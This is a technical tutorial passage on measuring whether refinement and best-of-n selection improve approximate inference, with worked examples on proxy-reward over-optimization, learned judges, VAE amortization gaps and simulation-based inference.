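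The upper estimate comes from running the same stages backwards, from posterior to prior, which yields a weight whose average is $1/p(x)$. The backward run has to start from an exact posterior draw, which is available only for simulated data. The experimenter draws $\theta$ from the prior, then simulates $x$ from $\theta$. Drawing $x$ first and then $\theta$ from the posterior would produce the same pairs with the same probabilities, so the $\theta$ that generated the data is an exact posterior draw.

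In the instrument example from the previous section, the true value of $\log p(y)$ for a reading of 1.0 is −1.43. One jump between prior and posterior brackets it with an average lower estimate of −4.23 and an average upper estimate of −0.71, a gap of 3.52 nats. If the draws mix perfectly at every stage, $T$ equal stages shrink the gap to $3.52/T$, or 0.035 nats with 100 stages. Real samplers mix less well and need more stages to reach the same gap.

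The 2015 paper treats the answer as ground truth once the estimates agree to within about 1 nat. This can be too coarse for measuring refinement, because missing one of two equal peaks adds only 0.69 nats to $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* obtained upper and lower estimates that agreed to within 0.1 nat on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and to within 1 nat on small photographs. For networks that output simple normal distributions, it measured amortization gaps of 1.3, 4.2 and 37 nats on these three datasets, respectively.

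For samplers that work by annealing, the gap between the two estimates can also be used to check the draws themselves. Grosse, Ancha and Roy proved that on average the gap is at least as large as $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, where $q$ is the distribution of the sampler's draws. They checked how tight this bound is on 7 × 7 grids, where they could compute everything exactly. When the sampler had trouble moving between peaks, the bound was close to the true value, at 2.31 nats against 1.84 on one grid and 1.18 against 1.09 on another. On an easy grid, the bound was 0.07 and the true value was 0.005. The bound is therefore useful for exposing a bad sampler, but poor at detecting small gains late in refinement.

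The method can also expose software errors. In one test, the upper estimate was well below the lower one, which is very unlikely if the code is correct. This result led to the discovery of a bug in how the programming language WebPPL sampled from multivariate normal distributions.

They suggest connecting such results to real data by estimating the model's broad settings, such as its noise level, from the real dataset and simulating new data with those settings. If the lower estimate levels off at a similar rate on both datasets, they are probably about equally hard for the sampler. They describe this check as heuristic and would prefer a stronger one.

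### A worked example

Let the true posterior be $N(2,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The network's first answer is $N(0,1)$. Refinement changes only the mean $m$, and each step closes a fifth of the distance to $c$, the value where the learned objective peaks:

$$m\leftarrow m+0.2\,(c-m),\qquad\text{so after } t \text{ steps}\quad m_t=c\,(1-0.8^t).$$

The KL divergence from the truth is $(m-2)^2/2$ in both directions and starts at 2. A learned score of $-(m-c)^2/2$ rises at every step, whatever the value of $c$.

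| Peak of the objective | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.0001 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| c = 5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 3.03 | 4.33 | 4.50 |
| c = 1 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| c = −1 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.18 | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| c = 2 (exact objective) | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0 |

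With c = 3, the answer is almost perfect at step 5 and then gets worse, but it still ends up better than it began. With c = 5, the answer is best at step 2, and from step 8 on it is worse than the network's first answer. With c = 1, the answer improves throughout, even though the objective is wrong. With c = −1, every step makes the answer worse.

The objectives that peak at 1 and at 3 are equally wrong and lead to the same final divergence, but only the one at 3 produces a turning point. The objectives at −1 and 5 both end at a divergence of 4.50, one after the answer gets steadily worse and the other after a large early improvement. The size of the objective's error determines where the curve ends, but the curve's shape also depends on where the error lies relative to the path. In this task, the answer improves and then gets worse if the learned peak lies beyond the truth. A curve that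 rises throughout is therefore not evidence that the objective is correct.

With more than one unknown, the path usually passes beside the truth instead of through it. Suppose a second mean starts at its correct value of 0, the truth is at (2, 0), and the learned peak is at (2, 1). The divergence falls from 2 to 0.40 at step 7 and then rises to 0.50, so stopping at the turning point gains little.

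### Weak optimizer or wrong objective?

In the example, the remaining error splits into two parts:

$$m_t-2=(c-2)-c\cdot0.8^t.$$

The objective error, $c-2$, stays the same however long refinement runs. The optimizer error, $c\cdot0.8^t$, is the remaining distance to the learned peak. With $c=3$, these errors are 1 and 0.98 at step 5, so they almost cancel and the answer is nearly perfect. That result depends on the step size as much as on the objective. If each step closed a tenth of the remaining distance instead of a fifth, the best answer would come at step 10.

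On a synthetic task, the experimenter can tell whether the optimizer or the learned objective is at fault by running the same steps on the exact objective. If that run also ends far from the truth, the optimizer is too weak or has had too little time. If it reaches the truth and the run on the learned objective does not, the learned objective is at fault. The comparison has to cover a long run because early results can mislead. Through step 7, the objective that peaks at 3 gives better answers than the exact one, but only because its more distant peak makes the steps larger.

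Lueckmann and colleagues encountered optimizer error. Several of their methods learn a likelihood and sample from the posterior with MCMC. On Two Moons, a single chain usually found only one of the two crescents. Performance improved significantly when they used 100 chains with better starting points and the same kind of learned likelihood. Without reference draws, a researcher could easily have blamed the learned likelihood for the missing crescent.

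Refining against the exact objective can give misleading results if that objective is harder to optimize than the learned one. For example, a sudoku checker that returns only "solved" or "not solved" provides no useful gradient, whereas a learned score may rise smoothly toward the solution. It therefore helps to check convergence on the learned objective too, by starting from many points and seeing whether longer runs still find higher scores.

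### The other controls

The plot has to include the network's first answer, before any refinement, even when the procedure starts somewhere else. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* started its optimization for each picture at the prior, which suits its purpose of finding the best possible answer. But if the curve starts there, much of its rise could be improvement that a single forward pass already provides.

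Refinement also has to beat other uses of the same computation, such as a larger network, more samples or the average of several networks. Running time alone can mislead, because it depends on the code. One method in Lueckmann and colleagues' benchmark took over 36 hours on a simple task until they rewrote its sampler to process chains in parallel, which cut the time to less than two hours. Counting network evaluations as well as hours helps distinguish a better method from a more efficient implementation.

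The stopping point must not depend on the truth for the queries under test. An experimenter who reports step 2 for c = 5 claims a divergence of 0.02, which no user could achieve without already knowing the answer. One option is a stopping rule based only on the objective. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* averaged the ELBO over every 100 steps and stopped after ten averages in a row without a new best. Under a learned objective, such a rule stops with the answer close to the wrong peak, but a user would get the same result. The other option is to choose the number of steps on separate tasks with known answers and then keep it fixed. If those tasks have c = 3, the number chosen is five, which gives a divergence of 0.93 on new tasks with c = 5. This is better than the start but far from 0.02. Lueckmann and colleagues warn more generally that using the known posteriors to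 tune a method to each benchmark task would hardly transfer to practice. They instead chose settings that worked best across tasks.

Finally, the experimenter has to repeat the whole experiment, including training the objective, with several random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. If only the refinement is repeated, every run optimizes the same learned objective with the same errors. The curve for each seed should be plotted separately. If one seed gives c = 3 and another c = 1, their average turns at step 7, although one curve turns at step 5 and the other never does.

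Averages over queries can hide harm in the same way. Suppose 80 of 100 queries have c = 3 and the other 20 have c = −1. After a long run, the average divergence has fallen from 2.0 to 1.3, but it has more than doubled for the 20 queries with c = −1. The median hides this even more, because it falls to 0.5. *Fast, accurate and lightweight sequential simulation-based inference using Gaussian locally linear mappings* (Häggström, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) plots the median classifier score over ten datasets inside a band from the lowest score to the highest. Such a band would reveal the bad cases here, but when queries start from unequal scores, one can get much worse without leaving the band. Comparing each query with its own first answer catches this, and the share of queries that got worse should be reported with the average.

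## Why does true quality peak, and when does it keep rising?

In the Gaussian refinement example, the answer improved and then got worse because the learned objective's maximum lay past the true answer. Best-of-n sampling can produce the same rise and fall without any gradient steps, and several versions of it have exact solutions.

### One exploit in a hundred

Suppose a model's answer to some question is correct with probability 0.50, wrong with probability 0.49, and an exploit with probability 0.01. An exploit here is a bad answer that the proxy overrates. The proxy ranks exploits above correct answers and correct answers above ordinary wrong ones. Best-of-n then succeeds when the n candidates include at least one correct answer and no exploit. The chance of drawing no exploit is $0.99^n$, and $0.49^n$ of that is the chance that every candidate is an ordinary wrong answer, so

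$$\text{success}(n)=0.99^n-0.49^n.$$

| Candidates n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 69 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Adding a candidate to a pool of $n$ changes the success rate by $0.51\times0.49^n-0.01\times0.99^n$. The first term is the gain, which roughly halves with each draw because the pool probably holds a correct answer already. The second is the loss from the risk that the new candidate is the first exploit, which barely shrinks. The sixth candidate has a gain of 1.4 percentage points and a loss of 1.0, while the seventh has a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 0.9, so the success rate peaks at six candidates even though the average proxy score keeps rising.

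This proxy would score very well on a standard test, preferring a correct answer to an incorrect one 98% of the time. If exploits were ten times rarer, with ordinary wrong answers replacing the rest, the peak in true quality would be higher (0.99) but would move only from n = 6 to n = 9. Quality would fall back to 0.50 much later, at n = 693 instead of n = 69.

### Four shapes, and sometimes more

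The same calculation works for any proxy. Rank all possible answers to a question by proxy score, let $u$ be an answer's position in that ranking from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at position $u$. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected true quality of best-of-n as

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The factor $nu^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's position. In the exploit example, $Q$ is 0 up to 0.49, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 above that, so the integral is $0.99^n-0.49^n$. As $n$ grows, the density concentrates near the top. At $n = 64$, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers about half the time, even though a defect confined to that 1% barely affects an average over ordinary answers.

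Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes for the curve of true quality against n, according to how true quality changes at the two ends of the proxy's ranking.

| Shape | True quality at the bottom of the ranking | True quality at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises or is flat | Rises or is flat |
| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | Rises | Falls |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | Falls | Rises |
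| Immediate decline | Falls or is flat | Falls or is flat |

They derive this from a theorem that the curve has at most one turn for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose one answer in 10,000 in the exploit example is correct and outscores even the exploits, which now make up 0.99% of answers. Success still peaks at 0.93, then falls to about 0.05 near n = 460 before climbing to 0.63 at n = 10,000 and approaching 1. Gui and colleagues prove the general result that $V$ has no more turns than $Q$. The four shapes therefore cover every case only when true quality turns at most once along the ranking. An average over easy and hard questions can turn several times even if the curve for each question turns once.

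The bottom of the ranking also poorly predicts the effect of adding a second candidate. For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that going from one candidate to two helps exactly when the proxy scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the very highest scores. As in the exploit example, a proxy can easily meet the first condition even though incorrect answers dominate its highest scores.

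### How often large errors occur

Exploits need not be a separate category. Yano and colleagues work out the case where the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a normal distribution. Success rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean score but incorrect answers have the larger spread. With few candidates the means matter most, and with many the spreads do. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

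$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c,\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores and $\mu_w,\sigma_w$ those of incorrect ones. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, then $n^\star$ is about 7. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, it is about 3,000, and an evaluator who stopped at a few hundred candidates could easily miss the decline. The formula is an estimate of scale and does not give the exact peak.

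Gui and colleagues analyze a proxy score that equals true quality, which is bounded, plus an independent random error. A very high score can then come from either a good answer or a large error. Whether true quality peaks or keeps rising depends on how much less likely an error is when it is one unit larger.

- If the errors are normal, each further unit is much less likely than the last. A high enough score almost guarantees a good answer, and true quality keeps rising toward its maximum.
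- If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink by a constant factor per unit, true quality levels off. Suppose half the answers are correct, correct answers have true score 1 and wrong ones 0, and the Laplace scale is 1. Best-of-n then approaches a success rate of 73% and never exceeds it.
- If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 100, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality. True quality eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen answer.

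How well best-of-n works depends heavily on whether the proxy's errors are independent of true quality. If the errors are normally distributed but vary most for bad answers, best-of-n can do worse than random choice, as in the result for correct and incorrect answers with unequal spreads.

In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found the predicted pattern. Heavy-tailed errors, drawn from Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, made true quality decline at every level of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, no decline appeared, although the theory requires one eventually. A curve that is still rising at the largest n in an experiment may therefore still fall at larger n. In one failing case with uneven errors, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

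They also examined real answers, using a public collection with 32 candidates per question, five tasks and 13 reward models that date from 2024 or earlier. In six of the 65 combinations of task and model, the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32, while with three others, selection lowered accuracy from the second candidate on. In the other 59 combinations, the highest-scored answers were better than average. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their own measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of candidates would help. The rare-exploit case, in which ranking accuracy is high but selection still fails, may therefore be uncommon in practice.

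### A judge with the wrong weights

So far the answers have come from a fixed list of types. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) solve a three-part model in which the answers are numbers and the generator has learned from data.

The first is a "teacher", a weight vector $w_T$ that defines the correct answer for an input $x$ of $d$ numbers as $\mu_T=w_T\cdot x/\sqrt d$. The generator is a Bayesian linear regression, with a normal prior on the weights centred on zero, fitted to training examples with noisy answers. For a new input, its posterior predictive distribution is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Because the prior pulls the weights toward zero, $m$ is usually a little smaller in size than $\mu_T$.

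The second part is a judge with its own weights $w_R$. It gives an answer $y$ the reward $r(y)=-(y-\mu_R)^2$, where $\mu_R=w_R\cdot x/\sqrt d$, so answers closer to $\mu_R$ score higher.

The selection rule draws $k$ answers from the generator and returns answer $y_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y_i)/T}$. The temperature $T$ sets how strictly selection follows the judge. At $T=0$ the rule is best-of-k, and at very high $T$ it picks almost at random. The error is the expected squared distance between the returned answer and $\mu_T$.

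For a single input with $T=0$ and a generator whose mean is exactly right ($m=\mu_T$), the results depend only on the judge's offset (the distance between $\mu_R$ and $\mu_T$ in units of $s$) when errors are measured in units of $s^2$.

| Judge's offset | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact reward) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
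| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 4.00 |
| No judge, average of the k draws | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |

With an offset of $c$, the error at k = 2 is $1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}e^{-c^2}$, so a second draw helps however wrong the judge is. If $c$ is below $1/\sqrt2$ (about 0.71), the error keeps falling toward $c^2$ with every further draw, but if $c$ is above that threshold, the error is lowest at a finite k.

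The last row shows that averaging the draws, with no judge at all, does at least as well as selection by a judge that is off by half a standard deviation. But averaging can't remove a bias in the generator's mean, and it makes no sense for answers such as computer programs.

When the generator's mean is also off, Halder and Pehlevan's formula for large k implies that the error eventually rises with k if

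$$(\mu_R-\mu_T)(\mu_R-m)>\tfrac12 s^2.$$

If the judge's preferred answer lies between the generator's mean and the truth, the left side is negative and the judge causes no late rise. The judge does cause a late rise if its preferred answer overshoots the truth far enough.

With an exact reward, the error at large k is

$$\frac{\pi s^2}{k^2}\,e^{(m-\mu_T)^2/s^2}.$$

The nearest of $k$ draws typically lies at a distance proportional to $1/k$ from the target, and squaring this distance gives the $1/k^2$ factor. Ten times as many draws cut the error a hundredfold. The exponential factor comes from the generator's bias, since few draws land near the truth when it lies far from $m$. A bias of two standard deviations multiplies the error by about 55. When training data are plentiful, extra draws reduce the error much more than the same proportional increase in data, though this advantage shrinks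 as the training answers get noisier.

The $1/k^2$ law requires a target to approach. When quality has no upper limit, it rises slowly even with perfect selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if candidates' true quality is normally distributed, the best of n exceeds the average by at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. The actual gap is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten candidates, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand.

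### Softer selection, and a better judge than the truth

For high temperatures, Halder and Pehlevan derive an expansion that holds for any generator, any loss $\ell$ (here the squared error) and any reward $r$ with finite moments:

$$\text{error}\approx \mathbb{E}[\ell]+\Big(1-\tfrac1k\Big)\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)}{T}+\Big(1-\tfrac1k\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac2k\Big)\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell,(r-\bar r)^2\big)}{2T^2}.$$

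Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, and the expectation and covariances are over the generator's unselected answers. The first covariance is negative when better answers get higher rewards, and if it were the only term, more draws would always help. The second is positive when bad answers tend to get extreme rewards, whether high or low. The factor multiplying it is zero at k = 2 and then grows, so the second term can outweigh the first at larger k. Raising $T$ shrinks the second term faster than the first, which increases the best k. Above some temperature, more draws always help.

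With unlimited draws, the regression model has an exact solution. The returned answers are normal with mean $(t\,m+\mu_R)/(t+1)$ and variance $t\,s^2/(t+1)$, where $t=T/(2s^2)$. Their mean is a weighted average of the generator's mean $m$ and the judge's preferred answer $\mu_R$, and a larger $t$ puts more weight on $m$.

This explains why the teacher's own weights are not the best reward at a fixed temperature. Suppose the truth is 1, the generator's mean is 0.8 and $t=1$. A judge that scores the true answer highest pulls the mean only halfway, to 0.9, while one that scores 1.2 highest pulls it to exactly 1 without changing the variance. In general, the best judge gives its highest score to $\mu_T+t(\mu_T-m)$, which overshoots the truth in the direction opposite to the generator's bias. With finite k, the overshoot in Halder and Pehlevan's approximate formula is larger by a factor of $k/(k-2)$.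 The overshoot disappears as the temperature falls to zero. Building such a judge requires knowing the generator's bias. Halder and Pehlevan suggest that a classifier trained to recognize a language model's systematic weaknesses could play a similar role.

The same solution shows how much soft selection reduces the error. With $m=\mu_T$ and a judge off by one standard deviation, the best temperature is $2s^2$, and the error with unlimited draws is 0.75, compared with 1.00 under strict selection. If the judge is off by two standard deviations, the best temperature is $14s^2$, and the error is 0.94 instead of 4.00. Both errors are slightly lower than the lowest that strict selection achieves at any k.

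### Small language models on GSM8K

Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same effects in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and several other small models wrote solutions after seeing eight worked examples. The judges were Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general language model that they prompted for a score from 0 to 10, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to check each step of a solution.

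With the process reward model, selection raised Llama's accuracy from 77% to 87%, and the error kept falling almost steadily as k grew. The decline looked like a power law with an exponent other than 2. In the paper's theory, the exponent is smaller when few draws land close to the target. The analogy is loose because a GSM8K answer is either right or wrong and has no distance from a target. An average over easy and hard questions can also resemble a power law.

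With the Mistral judge, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The curves had a best finite k and a best selection temperature, as the regression model predicts for a poor judge. When a more detailed prompt improved the judge, the best temperature fell and the best k stayed about the same, again as in the regression model. The judge's scores were erratic. In one example, the same solution got 0 under the short prompt and 5 under the detailed one. It is hard to tell a peak from noise when the whole gain is one point. Halder and Pehlevan present these tests as qualitative support only.

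### Fewer candidates or softer choice

Khalaf and colleagues tested such remedies on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, which kept the scores comparable. They used a trained reward model's scores as the proxy. For most responses they set the true reward equal to the proxy score, but in the top few percent they made the true reward fall as the proxy score rose. True reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, as the integral over $Q$ predicts for a ranking with one downward turn near the top.

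The HedgeTune algorithm looks for the turning point in true reward, called the "hacking threshold". It needs a calibration set of responses with both proxy and true scores. For best-of-n, it finds the n at which estimated true reward stops rising. For soft selection with a fixed number of candidates, it finds the temperature at which proxy score and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses that selection would return. Below that temperature, stricter selection favours responses that are worse on average. When the top 5% of responses were corrupted, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates onward. If true reward always falls as proxy score rises, the best setting ignores the proxy.

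The two remedies did about equally well on the real answers that Gui and colleagues studied. They used half of the data to choose a cap on the number of candidates and the other half to test it. On the six combinations where the top scores were misleading, the cap and a soft selection based on ranks each improved correctness by 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 candidates. Over all 65 combinations, the gains were below one percentage point. Both HedgeTune and the cap require true scores for some answers, which are readily available on a synthetic task.

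### Why distance from the start does not predict harm

A common safeguard limits how far optimization may move a model's answers from their starting distribution, measured by KL divergence. For best-of-n there is a simple bound, which Wahi takes from work by Beirami and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}n\,\|\,\text{start})\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The bound follows from the density $nu^{n-1}$ of the winner's position. The divergence of this density from a uniform one is exactly the right-hand side. If many answers share a score, the actual divergence is smaller. The bound is 0.96 nats at n = 6 and 3.6 nats at n = 100, while the actual divergences in the exploit example are 0.63 and 2.5 nats.

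The right-hand side depends on n but not on the proxy's quality. Wahi gives an exact example with five possible answers, whose starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005 and whose true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. A random answer has an expected true reward of 0.31. With a proxy that overrates the two rarest answers, best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.68 at n = 8 before it declines toward 0.10. A second proxy overrates the most common answer, whose true reward is 0. At n = 2, the true reward drops to 0.18 with this proxy but rises to 0.48 with the first, although the KL divergences are nearly equal (0.17 and 0.14 nats, respectively). An overrated answer can do harm at once if it is common, but takes many draws to find if it is rare.

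Moving further from the starting distribution can even be safer. In another of Wahi's examples, three answers start out equally likely and the proxy overrates only the second. Shifting probability toward the first answer reduces the overestimate, with a divergence of 0.28 nats, while a much smaller shift of 0.013 nats toward the second increases it.

Gaining as much proxy score as possible per unit of distance does not keep the true reward from falling either. Khalaf and colleagues designed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and achieves nearly the best possible trade-off between proxy score and distance. When they used it with a corrupted proxy, the true reward also peaked and then fell.

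The size of the proxy's error is also a poor guide to whether true quality will peak. A constant offset or any rescaling that preserves the ranking leaves best-of-n unchanged. Under soft selection, a constant offset still cancels out, but stretching the scores has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so it can make a harmless setting harmful.

A limit on KL divergence does restrict how much the proxy's average overestimate can change. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width $M$, Wahi shows that the change is at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. When true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1, $M$ can be as large as 2, and the overestimate can't change by more than 2 whatever the KL divergence is. With $M = 2$ and the best-of-n bound on KL, Wahi's limit reaches 2 at about 20 candidates and adds no information beyond that point.

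## Does refinement bring an approximate posterior closer to the true one?

Best-of-n returns a single answer, so one number can describe its true quality. Refining an approximate posterior changes both its centre and its spread, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

### Variational autoencoders

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers measured the gain from refinement on variational autoencoders and similar models. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks that are trained together. The decoder defines a model of the data by turning a latent vector $z$, drawn from a simple prior, into a distribution over images $x$. The encoder takes an image and returns $q$, an approximate posterior over the $z$ that generated it, usually a normal distribution with independent components.

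Let $q^*$ be the member of that family with the highest ELBO for the image at hand. By the ELBO identity, $\log p(x)$ exceeds the encoder's ELBO by the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* adds and subtracts the ELBO of $q^*$, which splits the divergence in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\log p(x)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

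Optimizing $q$ for one image can remove the amortization gap but not the approximation gap, because no member of the family has a smaller divergence from the true posterior than $q^*$.

| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Share that refinement can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

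A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap, but 1.11 nats remained on digits and 3.09 on clothing, so refinement could still improve the approximate posterior. These figures compare the encoder's output with the result of a long optimization and don't cover the steps in between.

In *Iterative Refinement of the Approximate Posterior for Directed Belief Networks*, Hjelm, Cho and colleagues (2015) used a related model whose latent units are either on or off. A recognition network first estimates each unit's probability of being on. Each refinement step draws 20 settings of the units, weights them by their joint probability with the data divided by their probability under $q$, and moves the estimates a tenth of the way toward the weighted average. Ignoring sampling noise, if the network's estimate for a unit is 0.5 and the posterior probability is 0.9, five steps bring the estimate to 0.66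 and 20 steps to 0.85.

They tracked the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ for weights $w$, which equals the number of draws when all weights are the same and falls toward 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight. The effective sample size was higher with 20 steps than with five. A comparison method without refinement had a low effective sample size throughout training and ended with a worse model. However, the effective sample size can be almost perfect even when the approximation misses half of the posterior. This happens in the example with two equal peaks, where the narrow answer that matches one peak gives nearly equal weights to all its draws.

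In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) trained a network to perform the refinement steps. The network takes the current estimate and the gradient of the ELBO and returns a new estimate. They plotted the average ELBO on validation digits over hundreds of steps. With the decoder fixed, any rise in the ELBO equals the fall in the estimate's divergence from the decoder's posterior, so the plot shows the true error at each step, up to an unknown constant. The network converged faster than conventional optimizers, reached better estimates, and remained stable for hundreds of steps, although it was trained with only 16.

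Models trained with these steps also predicted data better than models trained with an ordinary encoder. Negative log-likelihood fell from 84.14 to 83.84 nats on digits and from 5.82 to 5.64 bits per input dimension on small photographs. On word counts from news stories, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) fell from 323 to 285. Each comparison involves two separately trained decoders with different posteriors, so the numbers measure the quality of the whole model, not the accuracy of inference alone.

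### The posterior of a learned model

In all three studies, the "true" posterior belongs to a learned model. Handwritten digits come with no true $z$ to check an answer against. The decoder also adapts to the approximation used in training. On digits, *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* trained one model with independent normal distributions, and the best of these came within 1.4 nats of that model's posterior. It trained another model with a more flexible family, and the best independent normal was 24.6 nats from that model's posterior. Much of the first encoder's apparent accuracy thus came from the decoder learning posteriors that independent normals could fit well.

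As in the lawn example, refinement moves the answer toward the learned model's posterior whether or not that model describes how the data arose.

Ko and Domke's Amortized Factor Inference Networks (2026) avoid this problem by taking a fully specified statistical model as input. The input lists one factor for the prior and one for each observation, with each factor's type (such as normal or Student's t) and parameters. The network encodes every factor, adjusts each encoding based on the others, adds the encodings and decodes the sum into a normal distribution. This design imitates exact updating in normal models, where precisions (inverse variances) add. In the instrument example, the prior contributes a precision of 1 and the reading contributes 4, so the posterior precision is 5. Ko and Domke trained one network with 4.55 million parameters on models with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations.

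One pass gives an approximate posterior, and an optional importance sampling step reweights draws from it toward the exact posterior of the stated model. Ko and Domke report that the reweighted results match those of much longer runs of variational optimization and of NUTS, a standard MCMC sampler, with a fraction of the computation. They compare results only before and after reweighting, not over a series of refinement steps.

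Reweighting works only if the draws already cover the posterior reasonably well, and the decoder's design makes this hard for some models. To guarantee a valid distribution, the decoder makes each diagonal entry of the precision matrix larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If one of two unknowns has ten times the standard deviation of the other, this constraint rules out any correlation above 0.1. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the draws have the right variances but no correlation, the effective sample size is 19% of the number of draws. With eight such independent pairs (16 unknowns), it is about 1.7 per million draws.

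### New simulations or more steps

Many scientific simulators produce data from parameters but have no computable likelihood. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) uses a thrown ball as its example. The simulator takes an angle and returns a distance affected by random wind and measurement error. A distance of 13 metres fits either a low throw or a high one, so the posterior has two peaks. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues train an amortized network on 1,000 simulated throws.

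The network learns little about a distance of 13 metres from most of those 1,000 throws. After a first round, sequential methods draw new angles from the current estimate of the posterior for the observed distance, simulate those throws and train the network again.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared one-shot and sequential versions of the same methods on ten tasks. Some are simple statistical models, such as a normal distribution with ten unknown means. One task, called SLCP, has a simple likelihood but a posterior with four symmetrical peaks and sharp edges, and a second version adds 92 uninformative outputs to the data. Two tasks come from applied science. One is an epidemic model with unknown contact and recovery rates, and the other is the Lotka–Volterra model of two interacting species. The team ran every method on ten observations per task, with budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 simulations,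 and scored the final posterior with the classifier two-sample test.

At equal simulation budgets, the sequential versions came closer to the reference posteriors. The difference was small on the linear normal tasks but pronounced on most others, and the sequential versions showed diminishing returns as the budget grew. No method solved SLCP or Lotka–Volterra within the budget. The scores cover several budgets, so they show how true error changes with the number of simulations, although each point comes from a complete run with its own budget.

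A sequential round brings in new information about the simulator, which ordinary refinement can't do. In the lawn example, no number of refinement steps could correct the learned model's 2% chance of wet grass on a dry night. Simulating 1,000 more dry nights would estimate the true 10% to within about one percentage point and put the posterior for rain between roughly 0.67 and 0.71. By contrast, the extra MCMC chains that Lueckmann and colleagues ran on Two Moons used a fixed learned likelihood. They found a crescent that the likelihood already contained, but they could not have corrected an error in the likelihood.

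A sequential method also needs new simulations for every observation, whereas a one-shot network can be reused for all of them. A comparison at equal budgets leaves out this drawback. For ten observations, ten sequential runs of 10,000 simulations each use as many simulations as one network trained on 100,000.

### How diffusion samplers use a measurement

Diffusion models refine an answer over hundreds or thousands of steps. During training, noise gradually covers clean signals, and a network learns to estimate the clean signal from a noisy one. To generate a signal, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. It follows the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy signals. If the noisy signal is $x_t=\alpha x_0+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean signal and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, then

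$$\nabla\log p(x_t)=-\frac{x_t-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]}{\sigma^2}.$$

A perfect denoiser, which returns the average clean signal $\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]$, therefore gives the exact score.

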